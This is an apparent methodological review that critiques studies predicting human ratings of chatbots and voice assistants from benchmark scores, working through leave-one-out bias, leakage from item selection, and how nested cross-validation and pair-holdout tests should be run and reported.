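*A* has 160 rows of four numbers, one row per benchmark, and *B* has 55 rows of four, one per human rating. Centring makes every row add up to zero, so the rows span at most three independent directions, as in the regressions. The product of the two tables therefore has at most three non-zero singular values, and centred tables of random numbers would almost certainly give three as well. The paper's appendix gives the maximum as four, one per model, which makes finding only three seem informative.

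Spearman's correlation is Pearson's applied to rankings, so it has the same limit, and it also gave three non-zero values. Kendall's correlation compares models two at a time. Four models form six pairs, so its limit is six, and the researchers found four non-zero values. The same data therefore have three or four dimensions, depending on the formula. The relative strengths of the patterns are informative, but one would also expect a single dominant pattern from four models that differ mainly in size.

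### Predicting the fourth model from the other three

For their leave-one-model-out test, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each area and category of human rating. They first converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher number means a stronger preference for the Llama model.

For each held-out model, the paper plots predicted ratings against actual ones, and most points are close to the line where the two are equal. These predictions are the best evidence in the paper, better than any of the correlations, because a formula with 150 free weights fitted to three data points could have missed badly.

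Each of these regressions fits its three ratings exactly and predicts the fourth model's rating as a mix of those three, in proportions that add up to 1. The proportions depend only on the benchmark scores, so they are the same for every category. If the 34-billion model scored exactly halfway between the 13- and 70-billion models on every benchmark, every exact linear fit would put its rating halfway between theirs in maths, poetry and every other category. The 150 columns only determine where the held-out model falls relative to the other three, and its parameter count might have done that about as well.

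Predictions can also fall close to the line in these plots without using the benchmarks. Each plot contains many categories for one model, and all the Llama models may get higher ratings in some categories than in others. Suppose the four models' ratings, from smallest to largest, are 0.30, 0.33, 0.36 and 0.39 for code, and 0.60, 0.63, 0.66 and 0.69 for writing. Predicting the 34-billion model's ratings as the average of the other three gives 0.34 for code and 0.64 for writing. The true values are 0.36 and 0.66, so both points fall close to the line. Schaeffer and colleagues report neither an average error nor the error of a simple rule like this one, so readers cannot tell how much the benchmarks contributed.

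Theory supports the argument that a formula with far more weights than data points can predict well. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives the conditions under which the minimum-norm solution does so despite fitting noisy data perfectly. The sub-scores must vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in a great many others. The fit then spreads the errors in the ratings over the weak directions, where they have little effect on new predictions. Benchmark tables may well have this structure, with general ability as the strong direction and the quirks of 150 separate tests as the weak ones.

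Up to a constant factor that the theorem leaves open, the rating errors add this much to the squared prediction error:

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R}\right)$$

Here σ² is the variance of the errors in the ratings, *n* is the number of rated models, *k* is the number of strong directions and *R* is the effective number of weak ones. With three models, one strong direction and 150 equal weak ones, the bracket is 1/3 + 3/150, or about 0.35. This total looks tolerable, and the second term is tiny, as the argument for large formulas requires.

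The other part of the bound, which covers the error from having seen too few models to learn the true weights, is too large to be useful. Bartlett and colleagues bound this error by a multiple of the largest spread in ratings that the sub-scores could produce. The multiple shrinks roughly with the square root of *n* and is at least 0.58 when *n* is 3, even before another unspecified constant enlarges it. The result guarantees only that the error will be no larger than about the whole spread of the ratings. The theorem also assumes that the fitted models and the next one are random draws from the same population, but four sizes of Llama 2 are not a random sample of chatbots.

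Schaeffer and colleagues warn against over-interpreting their regressions, because the small sample and the assumption of linearity may limit how far the results extend to other models or other ways of collecting ratings. They call for more models and more human data. With only four models, this caution is better supported than the claims in their abstract, where they call benchmarks "surprisingly reliable predictors of human preferences" and offer a way to cut human annotation "without sacrificing rigor".

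### Chatbot Arena Estimate

Spangher, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Estimate*, used more models and no regression. The team, mostly at Google, wanted a single quick number for comparing internal models without putting them on Arena, and published its method in April 2025. It estimates quality from 14 short benchmarks in three groups:

- factual knowledge: six benchmarks, including general trivia, school science and claims about climate change
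- social sensitivity: six sets of questions about people who differ in race, sexuality or social class, some of them deliberately ambiguous
- problem solving: the MMLU papers in college mathematics and college computer science

They chose many of these benchmarks using an earlier study of 80 models, which had found clusters of benchmarks whose scores tend to rise and fall together. They took representatives from each cluster, then added other benchmarks because they were well known.

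To combine the scores, they treat a model's ability on each benchmark as uncertain. They represent a model with 80 right answers out of 100 by a beta distribution, a curve over the possible true success rates, centred on 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.04. They draw a success rate from each curve and use it to simulate new answers. They pool the simulated answers within a group to get a curve for the group, then pool the three groups the same way to get one overall score with a margin of error. Many of the models' margins overlap.

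Benchmarks count equally within each group, and the three groups count equally, so the result is close to an average of the three group averages. A model with 0.80 for facts, 0.90 for social sensitivity and 0.60 for problem solving would score about 0.77. The two problem-solving benchmarks count for a sixth each, and the other twelve for an eighteenth each. Arena scores influenced these weights, although no regression was used to fit them. Spangher and colleagues tried several ways of combining the benchmarks and kept the one that correlated best with Arena, which favours the method in any later comparison on the same models.

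They report a correlation of 0.92 between their estimate and Arena scores, against 0.77 for MMLU, which has about ten times as many questions. With the number of models in doubt, it is hard to say how much this means. The text says fourteen in one place and thirteen in others, and the p-values point to fewer. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong when no true relation exists. It depends only on the correlation and the number of models, through

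$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and a standard table for *t*. One can therefore work backwards from the published figures to the number of models:

| Comparison | Correlation | Published p-value | Models implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate and Arena | 0.92 | 0.0004 | 9 |
| Estimate and MMLU | 0.83 | 0.0015 | 11 |
| MMLU and Arena | 0.77 | 0.0033 | 12 |

With fourteen models, a correlation of 0.92 would have a p-value of about 0.000003, more than a hundred times smaller than the published one. The most likely explanation is that some models had no Arena or MMLU score when the researchers made the comparison. If so, the 0.92 and the 0.77 come from different sets of models, and the gap between them may be due to which models were left out. The 95% interval around 0.92 is about 0.66 to 0.98 with nine models, and the interval around 0.77 is about 0.35 to 0.93 with twelve. These figures don't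 establish that the new estimate correlates better with Arena scores than MMLU does.

A correlation of 0.92 over nine models is far higher than chance would produce, even allowing for the several schemes tried. But the models ranged from Google's small open Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, to the strongest commercial systems of 2024, so general strength could raise both the estimate and the human ratings, as size could among the Llama models. A third of the estimate comes from questions about social bias that models answer with a single letter, and few Arena voters are likely to have chosen between chatbots on that basis.

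## What did the study of seven voice assistants find?

Speech benchmarks were at first poor predictors of human preferences. In *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models*, Li, Held and colleagues (2025) had 484 people make spoken requests to six systems that answered in text, and collected 7,500 votes between pairs of answers. None of the 20 speech benchmarks tested had a rank correlation above 0.49 with the systems' win rates. A regression that predicted the votes from several benchmarks combined had an R-squared of only 0.30.

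Oddly, the largest positive weight in that regression went to a test of guessing the speaker's age, on which every system did worse than random guessing. Li and colleagues suspect that the test picks up systematic biases in the models rather than real differences in ability. With only six systems, the weight may also be due to chance.

Two of these researchers, Held and Yang, then worked with Gan on the study that supplied the seven ratings in the first section's table. Gan and colleagues published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. Participants held ten-minute conversations instead of making single requests, and gave marks from 1 to 6 instead of votes. The researchers also released HUMANS, a collection of small sets of benchmark items with fitted weights, for developers who want to predict how people will rate a new model.

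### What people did with the assistants

The participants were native English speakers in the United States, and the researchers randomly assigned each one an assistant. A fifth of the conversations were free chat, and two fifths had a goal, such as planning a week of meals and exercise. In the remaining two fifths, the assistant had to use simulated software tools, for example to book a flight or post about a food festival, and the researchers' software recorded which required steps the assistant completed.

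Gan and colleagues picked the seven assistants from their 18 models to cover different designs and sizes. Two of them, GPT-4o-audio-preview and GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview, produce speech directly. The other five write text, which the same OpenAI speech program read aloud. One of those five, GPT-4o-mini, also can't take in speech, so a second program transcribed what people said to it.

| Model | Overall | Under-standing | Natural-ness | Response quality | Task effectiveness | Tool steps completed |
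|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 4.98 | 5.37 | 4.37 | 5.12 | 4.95 | 68% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4.66 | 5.19 | 4.22 | 4.94 | 4.67 | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.51 | 5.16 | 4.13 | 4.77 | 4.75 | 64% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 4.21 | 4.87 | 4.00 | 4.58 | 4.39 | 37% |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 3.98 | 4.62 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.04 | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview | 3.69 | 4.74 | 3.55 | 4.30 | 4.18 | 56% |
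| Ultravox-v0.4-ToolACE-8B | 3.34 | 4.04 | 3.06 | 3.72 | 3.55 | 30% |

Every assistant got its best mark for understanding and its worst for naturalness. In written comments, 43% of the 621 people who complained about something mentioned a robotic or unnatural way of speaking, and only 9% mentioned poor speech recognition. But naturalness had the weakest correlation with overall satisfaction, at 0.63 across the 776 conversations, compared with 0.78 for task effectiveness. People seem to complain about unnatural speech but still be satisfied if the assistant completes the task.

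These distinctions almost disappear when the ratings are averaged by model. Across the seven models, every pair of the five scales has a correlation above 0.94. HUMANS fits a separate regression for each scale, but the seven averages follow nearly the same pattern on all five.

### How firm is the correlation of 0.85?

The plain average over the full benchmark correlates at 0.851 with the overall ratings. A selected subset of 200 items does equally well, and Gan and colleagues treat 0.85 as a ceiling. They suggest the ceiling may exist because benchmarks test correctness, while users also care about length, style and the flow of conversation.

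Seven models are too few to establish that there is a ceiling. The usual way to get an interval for a correlation is to convert it to

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which is roughly normally distributed with a standard error of one over the square root of *n* − 3, as LibreTexts' *Correlation* explains. For *r* = 0.851, *z* is 1.26. With seven models the standard error is 0.5, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from 0.28 to 2.24. Converted back, that is a correlation between 0.27 and 0.98. The true relation between this benchmark and user satisfaction could be weak or almost perfect. The formula also assumes a random sample of models, which a set chosen for its variety is not.

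Seven models form 21 pairs, and the plain average puts 17 of them in the same order as people did. In the other four, people preferred the model that the plain average ranks lower. It ranks GPT-4o-audio-preview below Gemini-2.5-Flash and, narrowly, below Qwen3-Omni, and it ranks GPT-4o-mini below Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral.

In all four cases, the model that people preferred had completed more of the tool steps. The difference is small between GPT-4o-audio-preview and Gemini, but GPT-4o-mini completed 64% of its steps and Qwen3-Omni only 37%. About 40% of the conversations involved tools, but only one of the benchmark's 40 tasks tests tool use, so tool use gets 2.5% of the weight in the plain average. The other tasks include identifying accents, diagnosing voice disorders and ranking language learners' pronunciation, which few participants would have needed. This explanation comes after the fact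 and rests on seven models, but it suggests that better weights exist.

### How the regression reaches 0.978

Gan and colleagues look for those weights with ridge regression on item scores. They test the formula as follows:

1. They leave out one model and fit the regression on the other six, choosing lambda by a further leave-one-out test within those six.
2. They use the resulting formula to predict the ratings of all seven models.
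3. They compute the correlation between the seven predictions and the seven real ratings.
4. They repeat this with each model left out in turn, and average the seven correlations.

The result is 0.978 for the selected subset of 100 items, 0.965 for 200 items and 0.949 for all 15,964. Gan and colleagues take this as evidence of "quality over quantity", arguing that extra items add noise that disturbs the weights.

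The weakness is in the second step. Six of the seven predictions in each round are in-sample, and with 100 weights they can be very accurate regardless of what the items measure. The researchers acknowledge that the test gives "inflated absolute values" and that its results are not directly comparable with the 0.851, which involves no fitting. But the abstract gives 0.85 and 0.98 in consecutive sentences without that warning, so a reader could easily conclude that the regression closed most of the gap.

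### What an empty method would score

Running a useless method through the same four steps measures the inflation. Suppose a method memorises the six ratings it is given and predicts their mean for the held-out seventh model. It uses no benchmark scores, so its prediction contains no information about that model.

Let *d* be the distance between the held-out model's rating and the mean of all seven ratings, *S* the sum of the seven squared distances, and *Q* the sum of squares of the other six ratings around their own mean. Because the guess equals the mean of the other six, the held-out model adds nothing to the spread of the predictions or to their covariance with the ratings. Both of those sums equal *Q*, while the spread of the real ratings is *S*. The correlation for that round is therefore

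$$r = \frac{Q}{\sqrt{Q\,S}} = \sqrt{\frac{Q}{S}} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{7}{6}\cdot\frac{d^2}{S}}$$

The seven overall ratings have a mean of 4.196, and *S* is 1.971. GPT-4o-audio-preview is 0.786 above the mean, so *d*² is 0.617, the fraction under the root comes to 0.365, and the correlation is the square root of 0.635, or 0.80. The other rounds work the same way:

| Held-out model | Real rating | Guess | Correlation over all seven |
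|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 4.98 | 4.07 | 0.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4.66 | 4.12 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.51 | 4.14 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 4.21 | 4.19 | 1.00 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 3.98 | 4.23 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview | 3.69 | 4.28 | 0.92 |
| Ultravox-v0.4-ToolACE-8B | 3.34 | 4.34 | 0.75 |

The average is 0.91. A method with no information about the held-out model thus beats the plain average's 0.851 on this measure.

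The particular ratings hardly affect the average correlation. The seven values of *d*² add up to *S*, so the squared correlations always average 5/6, and the average correlation can't exceed the square root of that, 0.913. For *n* models the limit is the square root of (*n* − 2)/(*n* − 1), which rises with *n* because a larger share of the predictions is in-sample. With 20 rated models, the same empty method could score as much as 0.97.

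The guesses in the table also run in the opposite order to the real ratings, because leaving out a high rating lowers the mean of the rest. The correlation between the seven held-out guesses and the real ratings is exactly −1. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows that this happens in any leave-one-out test, whatever the data. The same empty method therefore scores 0.91 with the in-sample predictions included and −1 without them.

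To get a sense of what 0.978 might mean, suppose the method still memorises six ratings but has some information about the seventh. Its prediction then lies somewhere between the mean of the other six and the true rating:

| Prediction for the held-out model | Average error in points | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the distance in the wrong direction | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| The mean of the other six | 0.53 | 0.91 |
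| A quarter of the way to the true rating | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Halfway to the true rating | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| The true rating | 0 | 1.00 |

For a method of this kind, a correlation of 0.978 would mean covering a little under half the distance, and the full benchmark's 0.949 about a quarter. That would be useful, but far from the near-perfect prediction that a correlation of 0.98 suggests.

Ridge regression doesn't necessarily memorise the data exactly, so the table is only a rough guide. A strong penalty can take the score below 0.91 even if the held-out predictions are good, while a weak one with 100 items comes close to memorising. Gan and colleagues chose lambda by leave-one-out tuning, which may have led them to weak penalties, because Austin and colleagues found that this method can be biased against strong ones. A score of 0.978 suggests that the weights carry some information about the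 held-out model, but it isn't enough to determine how much.

### Ranking two held-out models

An appendix reports a fairer test, which uses no in-sample predictions. Gan and colleagues leave out two models, fit the regression on the other five, and check whether it ranks the two in the same order as people did. They do this for all 21 pairs. Random guessing would get half the pairs right on average.

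The comparison is with scores that use no human ratings. For the selected subsets, these scores weight each item by how much of the benchmark it stands for. The table gives the share of pairs in the right order:

| Items | Selected, regression | Selected, no fitting | Random, regression | Random, no fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.797 | 0.809 | 0.625 | 0.705 |
| 30 | 0.833 | 0.816 | 0.676 | 0.774 |
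| 50 | 0.882 | 0.825 | 0.715 | 0.802 |
| 100 | 0.883 | 0.828 | 0.757 | 0.830 |
| 200 | 0.878 | 0.850 | 0.800 | 0.846 |
| All 15,964 | 0.857 | 0.810 | – | – |

With 100 selected items, the regression gets about 18.5 of the 21 pairs right (0.883), compared with 17.4 without fitting. These figures are averages over 100 random seeds, each of which gives a somewhat different subset. On the full benchmark, the regression gets 18 pairs right, compared with 17 for the plain average.

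That last difference is a single pair. One of the plain average's four errors is in ordering GPT-4o-audio-preview and Qwen3-Omni, whose averages both round to 0.575. If GPT-4o-audio-preview had come out ahead by a thousandth of a point, the plain average would have had 18 pairs right, the same number as the fitted weights.

The published standard errors make the results look more certain than they are. For the 100 selected items they are 0.003 with the regression and 0.004 without, which is very small next to the gap of 0.055. But these errors describe variation over the random seeds, and every seed uses the same seven models and the same 21 pairs. They show how much the result depends on which items the procedure picks, but not how much it would change with seven other assistants, which is what a developer with a new model needs to know. The 21 pairs aren't independent evidence on that either,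 because each model appears in six of them. The target itself would also be different if chance in the conversations had moved one model's rating past a neighbour's.

Fitting a regression to randomly chosen items made the rankings less accurate at every size tested. With 100 random items, the regression ranked 0.757 of the pairs correctly, compared with 0.830 without fitting, a difference of about one and a half pairs. Gan and colleagues conclude that regression amplifies both the signal in good items and the noise in uninformative ones, so the items need to be selected carefully first. Without fitting, random subsets of 100 items did as well as selected ones.

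However, the held-out models influenced the selection, because Gan and colleagues built the final subsets by grouping items according to the scores of all 18 models, including the seven that people rated. The procedure never used the human ratings, so this leak is milder than fitting on them would have been. Still, the chosen items represent the benchmark well for these particular models, including the two in each held-out pair, and might not do so for a new model. The random subsets did not have this advantage, so the leak may account for part of the gap between 0.883 and 0.757.

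The leak from selecting items with the held-out models included probably doesn't explain most of the result. In a separate experiment on predicting full benchmark scores, subsets chosen without the test models still worked well for those models. Settling the question for human ratings would require selecting the items again for each of the 21 splits, without the held-out pair. The full-benchmark comparison has no such leak because it involves no selection, but there the advantage of fitting comes from a single pair.

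### Relative comparisons and refitting

Gan and colleagues defend the 0.978 as a relative measure. They argue that the test can rank subsets fairly, even though all the scores are too high, because every regression goes through the same test. This is reasonable but not guaranteed, since one regression may fit the six known ratings more closely than another and score higher without predicting the seventh any better. The ranking test gives the same order for the larger selected subsets, with 100 items first, then 200, then the full benchmark, but the first and last differ by only about half a pair.

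They also acknowledge the study's limits. The raters were all native English speakers in one country, and the items cover conversation but not, for instance, music. They say that having only seven models limits how well the regression will apply to new designs, that their main test may overestimate the regression's accuracy, and that much more capable future models may cause further problems.

The released weights were fitted on all seven rated models, which uses all the available data but leaves no rated model to test them on. The released subset for each size is the one with the highest average cross-validated correlation among the 100 seeds. Choosing the best of 100 tends to make that correlation overstate how well the subset predicts ratings.

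The researchers recommend collecting human ratings for any model with a substantially new design and then fitting the weights again. For new benchmark tasks, they say developers can select items and refit the weights without new ratings, because the existing ratings remain valid.

In the second case, the ratings may remain valid, but the regression also needs the rated models' scores on the new tasks, so someone has to run those models. According to its *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI planned to shut down the December 2024 versions of GPT-4o-audio-preview and GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview on 23 July 2026, along with a version of the speech program that the other five assistants used. If people rated those versions, then after the shutdown the regression for any new task can use at most five rated models, and those five may no longer sound the way they did in the conversations.

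## How should a fitted proxy be tested on models it has not seen?

A test should estimate how far a proxy's prediction for a new model will be from the rating people would give. Researchers can do this with models that people have already rated, provided each model's rating does not affect the weights, the choice of items or the lambda used to predict that model's rating.

The test also has to hold out whole models. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) advises splitting data by whatever will be new in use. In its example, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as 30 data points if the method is meant for new people. By the same reasoning, the 776 conversations with seven voice assistants count as seven data points. If the conversations were split in half at random, every assistant would appear in both halves, and a formula could do well on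 the test by memorising each assistant's average rating.

### Nested cross-validation

The full procedure has an inner loop that chooses lambda and an outer loop that measures the error:

```
for each rated model m:
    train = every rated model except m
    for each candidate lambda:
        for each model k in train:
            using only train without k:
                scale the scores, select items, fit the weights
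            predict k; add the squared error to this lambda's total
    best = the lambda with the smallest total
    using only train:
        scale the scores, select items, fit the weights with best
    predict m and store the prediction
    fit each simple rival on train, predict m, store that too
compute every reported measure from the stored predictions
```

With seven models and nine candidate lambdas, each outer round needs 54 inner fits and one final fit, so the whole test takes 385 fits. In the dual form, each fit means solving at most six equations, so the test needs negligible compute.

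The inner errors cannot double as the reported result, because the lowest of several measured errors is usually low partly by luck. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, give a short proof. If *m* with the subscript *i* is the measured error of candidate *i*, then

$$E[\min(m_1,\dots,m_c)] \le \min(E[m_1],\dots,E[m_c])$$

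The left side is the average measured error of the winning candidate, and the right side is the true error of the best candidate. Suppose two lambdas both have a true error of 0.5 points, and each measured error is independently either 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. At least one measured error is 0.4 three times in four, so the lower of the two averages 0.45.

The same rule applies to choices researchers make by hand. For instance, Spangher and colleagues chose the method of combining benchmarks whose scores correlated best with Arena. A nested test would have repeated that choice inside each fold.

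Each stored prediction is for a model left out of the fit that produced it, unlike most of the predictions behind Gan and colleagues' correlation of 0.978. Simple baselines provide a reference point for the errors. On a scale from 1 to 6, guessing the mean of the other six voice assistants already gives an average error of 0.53 points, so a proxy with an average error of 0.4 improves on that guess by only 0.13. Other useful baselines are a straight line from the plain average to the rating, a line from the parameter count or release date, and the rating of the most similar model in the training set. If the proxy uses a selected subset of items, *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, also recommends a comparison with random subsets.

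### Choosing benchmarks before the split

The most damaging shortcut is to choose the benchmarks that match the ratings across all the models and only then hold some models out, because even benchmarks with purely random scores will pass that test.

Take seven rated models and 160 benchmarks whose scores are random numbers. For seven models, Student's formula for chance correlations becomes

$$f(r) = \frac{8}{3\pi}(1-r^2)^{3/2}$$

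The area under this curve beyond 0.9 and −0.9 is 0.00575, so any one benchmark has about a 0.6% chance of a correlation that strong. The chance that at least one of 160 independent benchmarks has one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00575)^{160} \approx 0.60$$

The typical (median) strength of the best benchmark is the value that all 160 have a 50% chance of falling below. Each benchmark exceeds that value with probability 1 − 0.5^(1/160), or 0.0043, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.91.

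| Noise benchmarks searched | Typical strength of the best correlation, seven models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 40 | 0.84 |
| 160 | 0.91 |

If the researcher accepts only positive correlations, the highest of 160 is typically 0.88. If correlations in either direction count, the strongest would typically be above 0.99 with four models and about 0.61 with twenty. Real benchmarks overlap, so 160 of them give fewer than 160 independent chances of a strong correlation. Even if they gave only 20, the strongest would still typically reach 0.79.

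Leave-one-model-out testing doesn't expose the problem if the researcher has already chosen the benchmark using all seven ratings. A line fitted from the winning noise benchmark to those ratings has a typical error of about 0.41 standard deviations of the ratings. Refitting the line without one model multiplies that model's error by 1/(1 − *h*), where *h* measures how strongly the model pulls the line towards itself and averages 2/7. This raises the typical error to around 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.17 for guessing the mean of the other six ratings. The noise benchmark appears to halve the error because the researcher chose it partly for matching the rating that the test is meant to hide. The advantage would disappear if they chose the benchmark afresh in each fold using only the other six ratings.

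Experiments on larger datasets show the same effect, but smaller. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) added 150 to 300 columns of noise to each of eight datasets and kept the best 25 columns. Sharma measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Selecting the columns before the split raised AUC by 1.93 percentage points on average, and by about 5 points on two small datasets of 150 and 250 rows. Scaling the columns before the split changed AUC by less than 0.01 points.

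*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found a similar contrast across 2,047 datasets. Performing scaling and similar steps on the full data changed AUC by at most about half a point, while picking a model by its test performance raised it by four points.

Neither result shows that scaling first is harmless with seven models. Roth's datasets all had at least 100 rows, and the bias from scaling grows with the ratio of columns to rows. A regression on 100 items from seven models has about 14 columns per row. Scaling inside the fold avoids that risk with almost no extra work. A conversion that researchers fix in advance, such as Gan and colleagues' rule that a five-second response scores 0, doesn't need refitting because it doesn't depend on the models in the study.

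### Relatives and later releases

Different train-test splits estimate the error for different kinds of new model. Ling and colleagues recommend matching the split to the intended use, and they say that item selection and tuning also must not use the held-out models.

| Held out | Fitted on | Estimates the error for |
|---|---|---|
| One model | All other rated models | A model much like those already rated |
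| One developer's whole family | Other developers' models | The first model from a new developer |
| All models released after a date | Older models | The next release |

The first split overstates the proxy's accuracy when close relatives of the held-out model stay in the training set. In the earlier maths and chat example, models A, B and C fit several formulas exactly. Suppose B's developer releases a small update that scores 51 in maths and 61 in chat, and people rate it 3.6. The maths formula predicts 1 + 0.05 × 51 = 3.55, and the chat formula predicts 0.5 + 0.05 × 61 = 3.55. Equal weights also give 3.55, as does the formula with −0.05 on maths and 0.10 on chat. All four pass the test with an error of 0.05, but their predictions for model D range from 1.5 to 5.5.

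A formula's predictions for two models differ by the weighted sum of the differences in their sub-scores. When two models have almost the same sub-scores, any formula with moderate weights that fits one will predict nearly the same rating for the other. Testing the formula on the second model then mostly measures whether related models get similar ratings.

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, studied a related task, predicting a model's remaining benchmark scores from five selected benchmarks. Holding out whole model families instead of random models lowered R-squared in eight of eleven collections. It fell from 0.77 to 0.62 for models that turn text into numerical vectors, and from 0.72 to 0.38 on Stanford's HELM Lite collection, but only from 0.92 to 0.90 on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Smola notes that the MMLU figure understates the drop because families were identified by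 name, so modified versions of held-out models stayed in the training set if they had unrelated names. Bowyer and colleagues also repeated their comparison with whole families held out. Their best method again performed best, though its interval overlapped with those of some other methods.

A family split may be barely possible when few models have been rated. Three of the seven voice assistants come from OpenAI, so holding out that family leaves four models for the fit. Schaeffer and colleagues had only Llama 2 models, so they could not have run this test.

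Time-ordered tests must be scored carefully because R-squared depends on which models' average is used as the baseline. If newer models are much better than older ones, the older models' average is a poor guess for all of them, and a formula can get a high R-squared just by predicting that newer models are better. In one of Smola's tests, on data from the research group Epoch AI, benchmarks chosen using 119 models from before January 2025 predicted the scores of later models with an R-squared of 0.635. Measured against the later models' average, the same approach scored −0.963, which is worse than guessing that average every time.

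### Why leave-one-out can also make a method look too bad

Leave-one-model-out has the opposite fault when researchers compute a correlation from the held-out predictions. Guessing the mean of the other six voice assistants gave a correlation of exactly −1 with the real ratings, and two lines of algebra show why. For held-out model *m*, the guess is

$$p_m = \frac{n\bar{y} - y_m}{n-1} = \frac{n}{n-1}\,\bar{y} - \frac{1}{n-1}\,y_m$$

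The first term is the same in every fold, so the guesses always lie on a falling straight line against the real ratings.

The effect can also hide real information. Suppose a method's prediction is always a fraction *s* of the way from the training mean to the true rating. Its predictions rise with the ratings only if *s* is greater than 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of models. With seven models and *s* = 0.1, the method is more accurate than the training mean for every model, but its predictions still have a correlation of −1 with the ratings.

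Austin and colleagues call this distributional bias. They tested several methods on random data, where a fair test would give an average AUC of 0.5. Logistic regression with a ridge-type penalty averaged 0.23, because it tends to predict values near the training mean. Random forests, which do this less, averaged 0.48.

A stronger penalty pulls predictions closer to the mean, so the bias affects the choice of penalty strength, lambda. On the random data, models with the strongest penalties had an AUC of 0 and those with the weakest had 0.48, although none could really do better or worse than chance. In a medical dataset on complications of cancer immunotherapy, ordinary leave-one-out favoured penalty strengths between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻², while the corrected version favoured strengths between 10² and 10⁵. Nesting the cross-validation loops did not remove the bias.

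Their remedy, rebalanced leave-one-out, removes a second data point from each training set. For yes-or-no outcomes, it removes a point with the opposite outcome to the held-out case, so every training set has the same balance of outcomes. This raised the median AUC from 0.74 to 0.81 on 49 public datasets. For numerical outcomes, an exact match is rarely available, so the procedure removes the point that brings the training mean closest to the overall mean without passing it. If no removal helps, it keeps all the remaining points. The gains were much smaller for numerical outcomes, and the median R-squared stayed at 0.44 when the regressions used all the predictors.

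The rebalanced version is of limited use for the seven voice assistants. When GPT-4o-audio-preview is held out, for example, the rule also removes GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview, which leaves five models and moves the training mean from 4.07 to 4.14. Over all seven folds, the range of the training means shrinks from 0.27 to 0.09 points, but their correlation with the real ratings is still about −0.8. Austin and colleagues advise against the seemingly simpler fix of subtracting each fold's training mean from its prediction, because a similar adjustment made some methods look better than they were.

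The pseudocode chooses lambda by squared error, which is a safer measure because it compares each prediction with its own rating and never with predictions from other folds. When the prediction is the training mean, the leave-one-out squared error equals, on average, the squared error on a new model from the same population.

### Holding out pairs

To test whether a proxy ranks models correctly, researchers have to compare two models' predictions, which should come from the same fit. In leave-one-model-out cross-validation, they always come from different fits. Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018), in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, trace the resulting bias to the part of a prediction that doesn't depend on the case, such as the constant in a linear formula. The constant changes from fit to fit, so one model may rank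 above another only because their predictions came from different fits.

Leave-pair-out, which Gan and colleagues used on the 21 pairs of voice assistants, avoids this because one fit produces both predictions. Adapted from yes-or-no outcomes to ratings, the share of correctly ordered pairs is

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} H\!\left[\left(\hat{y}_i^{(-ij)} - \hat{y}_j^{(-ij)}\right)\left(y_i - y_j\right)\right]$$

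where the superscript marks a formula fitted without models *i* and *j*, and *H* is 1 for a positive number, 0 for a negative one and one half for zero. Both predictions contain the same constant, so it cancels. A method that predicts the training mean gives both models the same value and scores 0.5, as an uninformative method should.

Montoya Perez and colleagues checked this with ridge regression on 30 simulated cases. With ten columns of noise, leave-one-out gave AUCs well below 0.5, while leave-pair-out gave AUCs close to 0.5. With 1,000 columns of noise, the two methods gave similar AUCs. The researchers kept the penalty fixed, and it probably shrank the predictions much less with so many columns. A proxy with many more items than models may therefore avoid most of the bias if its penalty is weak, but not if it is strong.

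Holding out pairs leaves a smaller training set, with five of the seven voice assistants instead of six. The pairwise results can also reveal unstable weights. If the proxy ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, the three formulas behind those comparisons, each fitted without a different pair, cannot all have the same weights. Seven models can produce at most 14 such cycles, and a count well above zero means that single models strongly influence the weights.

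### What to report

A study of a fitted proxy should report the following, with the same figures for each rival:

- the average held-out error in rating points, and whether predictions tend to be too high or too low
- the share of held-out pairs in the right order, with closely rated pairs shown separately
- intervals that reflect the choice of models
- the result of a permutation test
- the error on models released after the weights were fixed

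Closely rated pairs need separate treatment because the human ranking of them may be uncertain. For example, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini are 0.16 points apart, and the standard error of that difference is also about 0.16, so a proxy that reverses them may not be wrong.

Ordinary intervals from cross-validation are too narrow because the folds share most of their training data. In Roth's datasets, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true value only about 55% of the time. Smola uses a standard correction, which for 50 overlapping splits makes the intervals 2.6 times as wide.

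A simple alternative is to resample the stored held-out predictions, as Tsamardinos and colleagues do. The researcher draws seven models at random with replacement, computes the measure, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. The researcher should not refit the weights on the resampled models, because copies of one model could then land in both the training and the test set. The interval leaves out variation in the weights, and with seven models it is likely to be too narrow.

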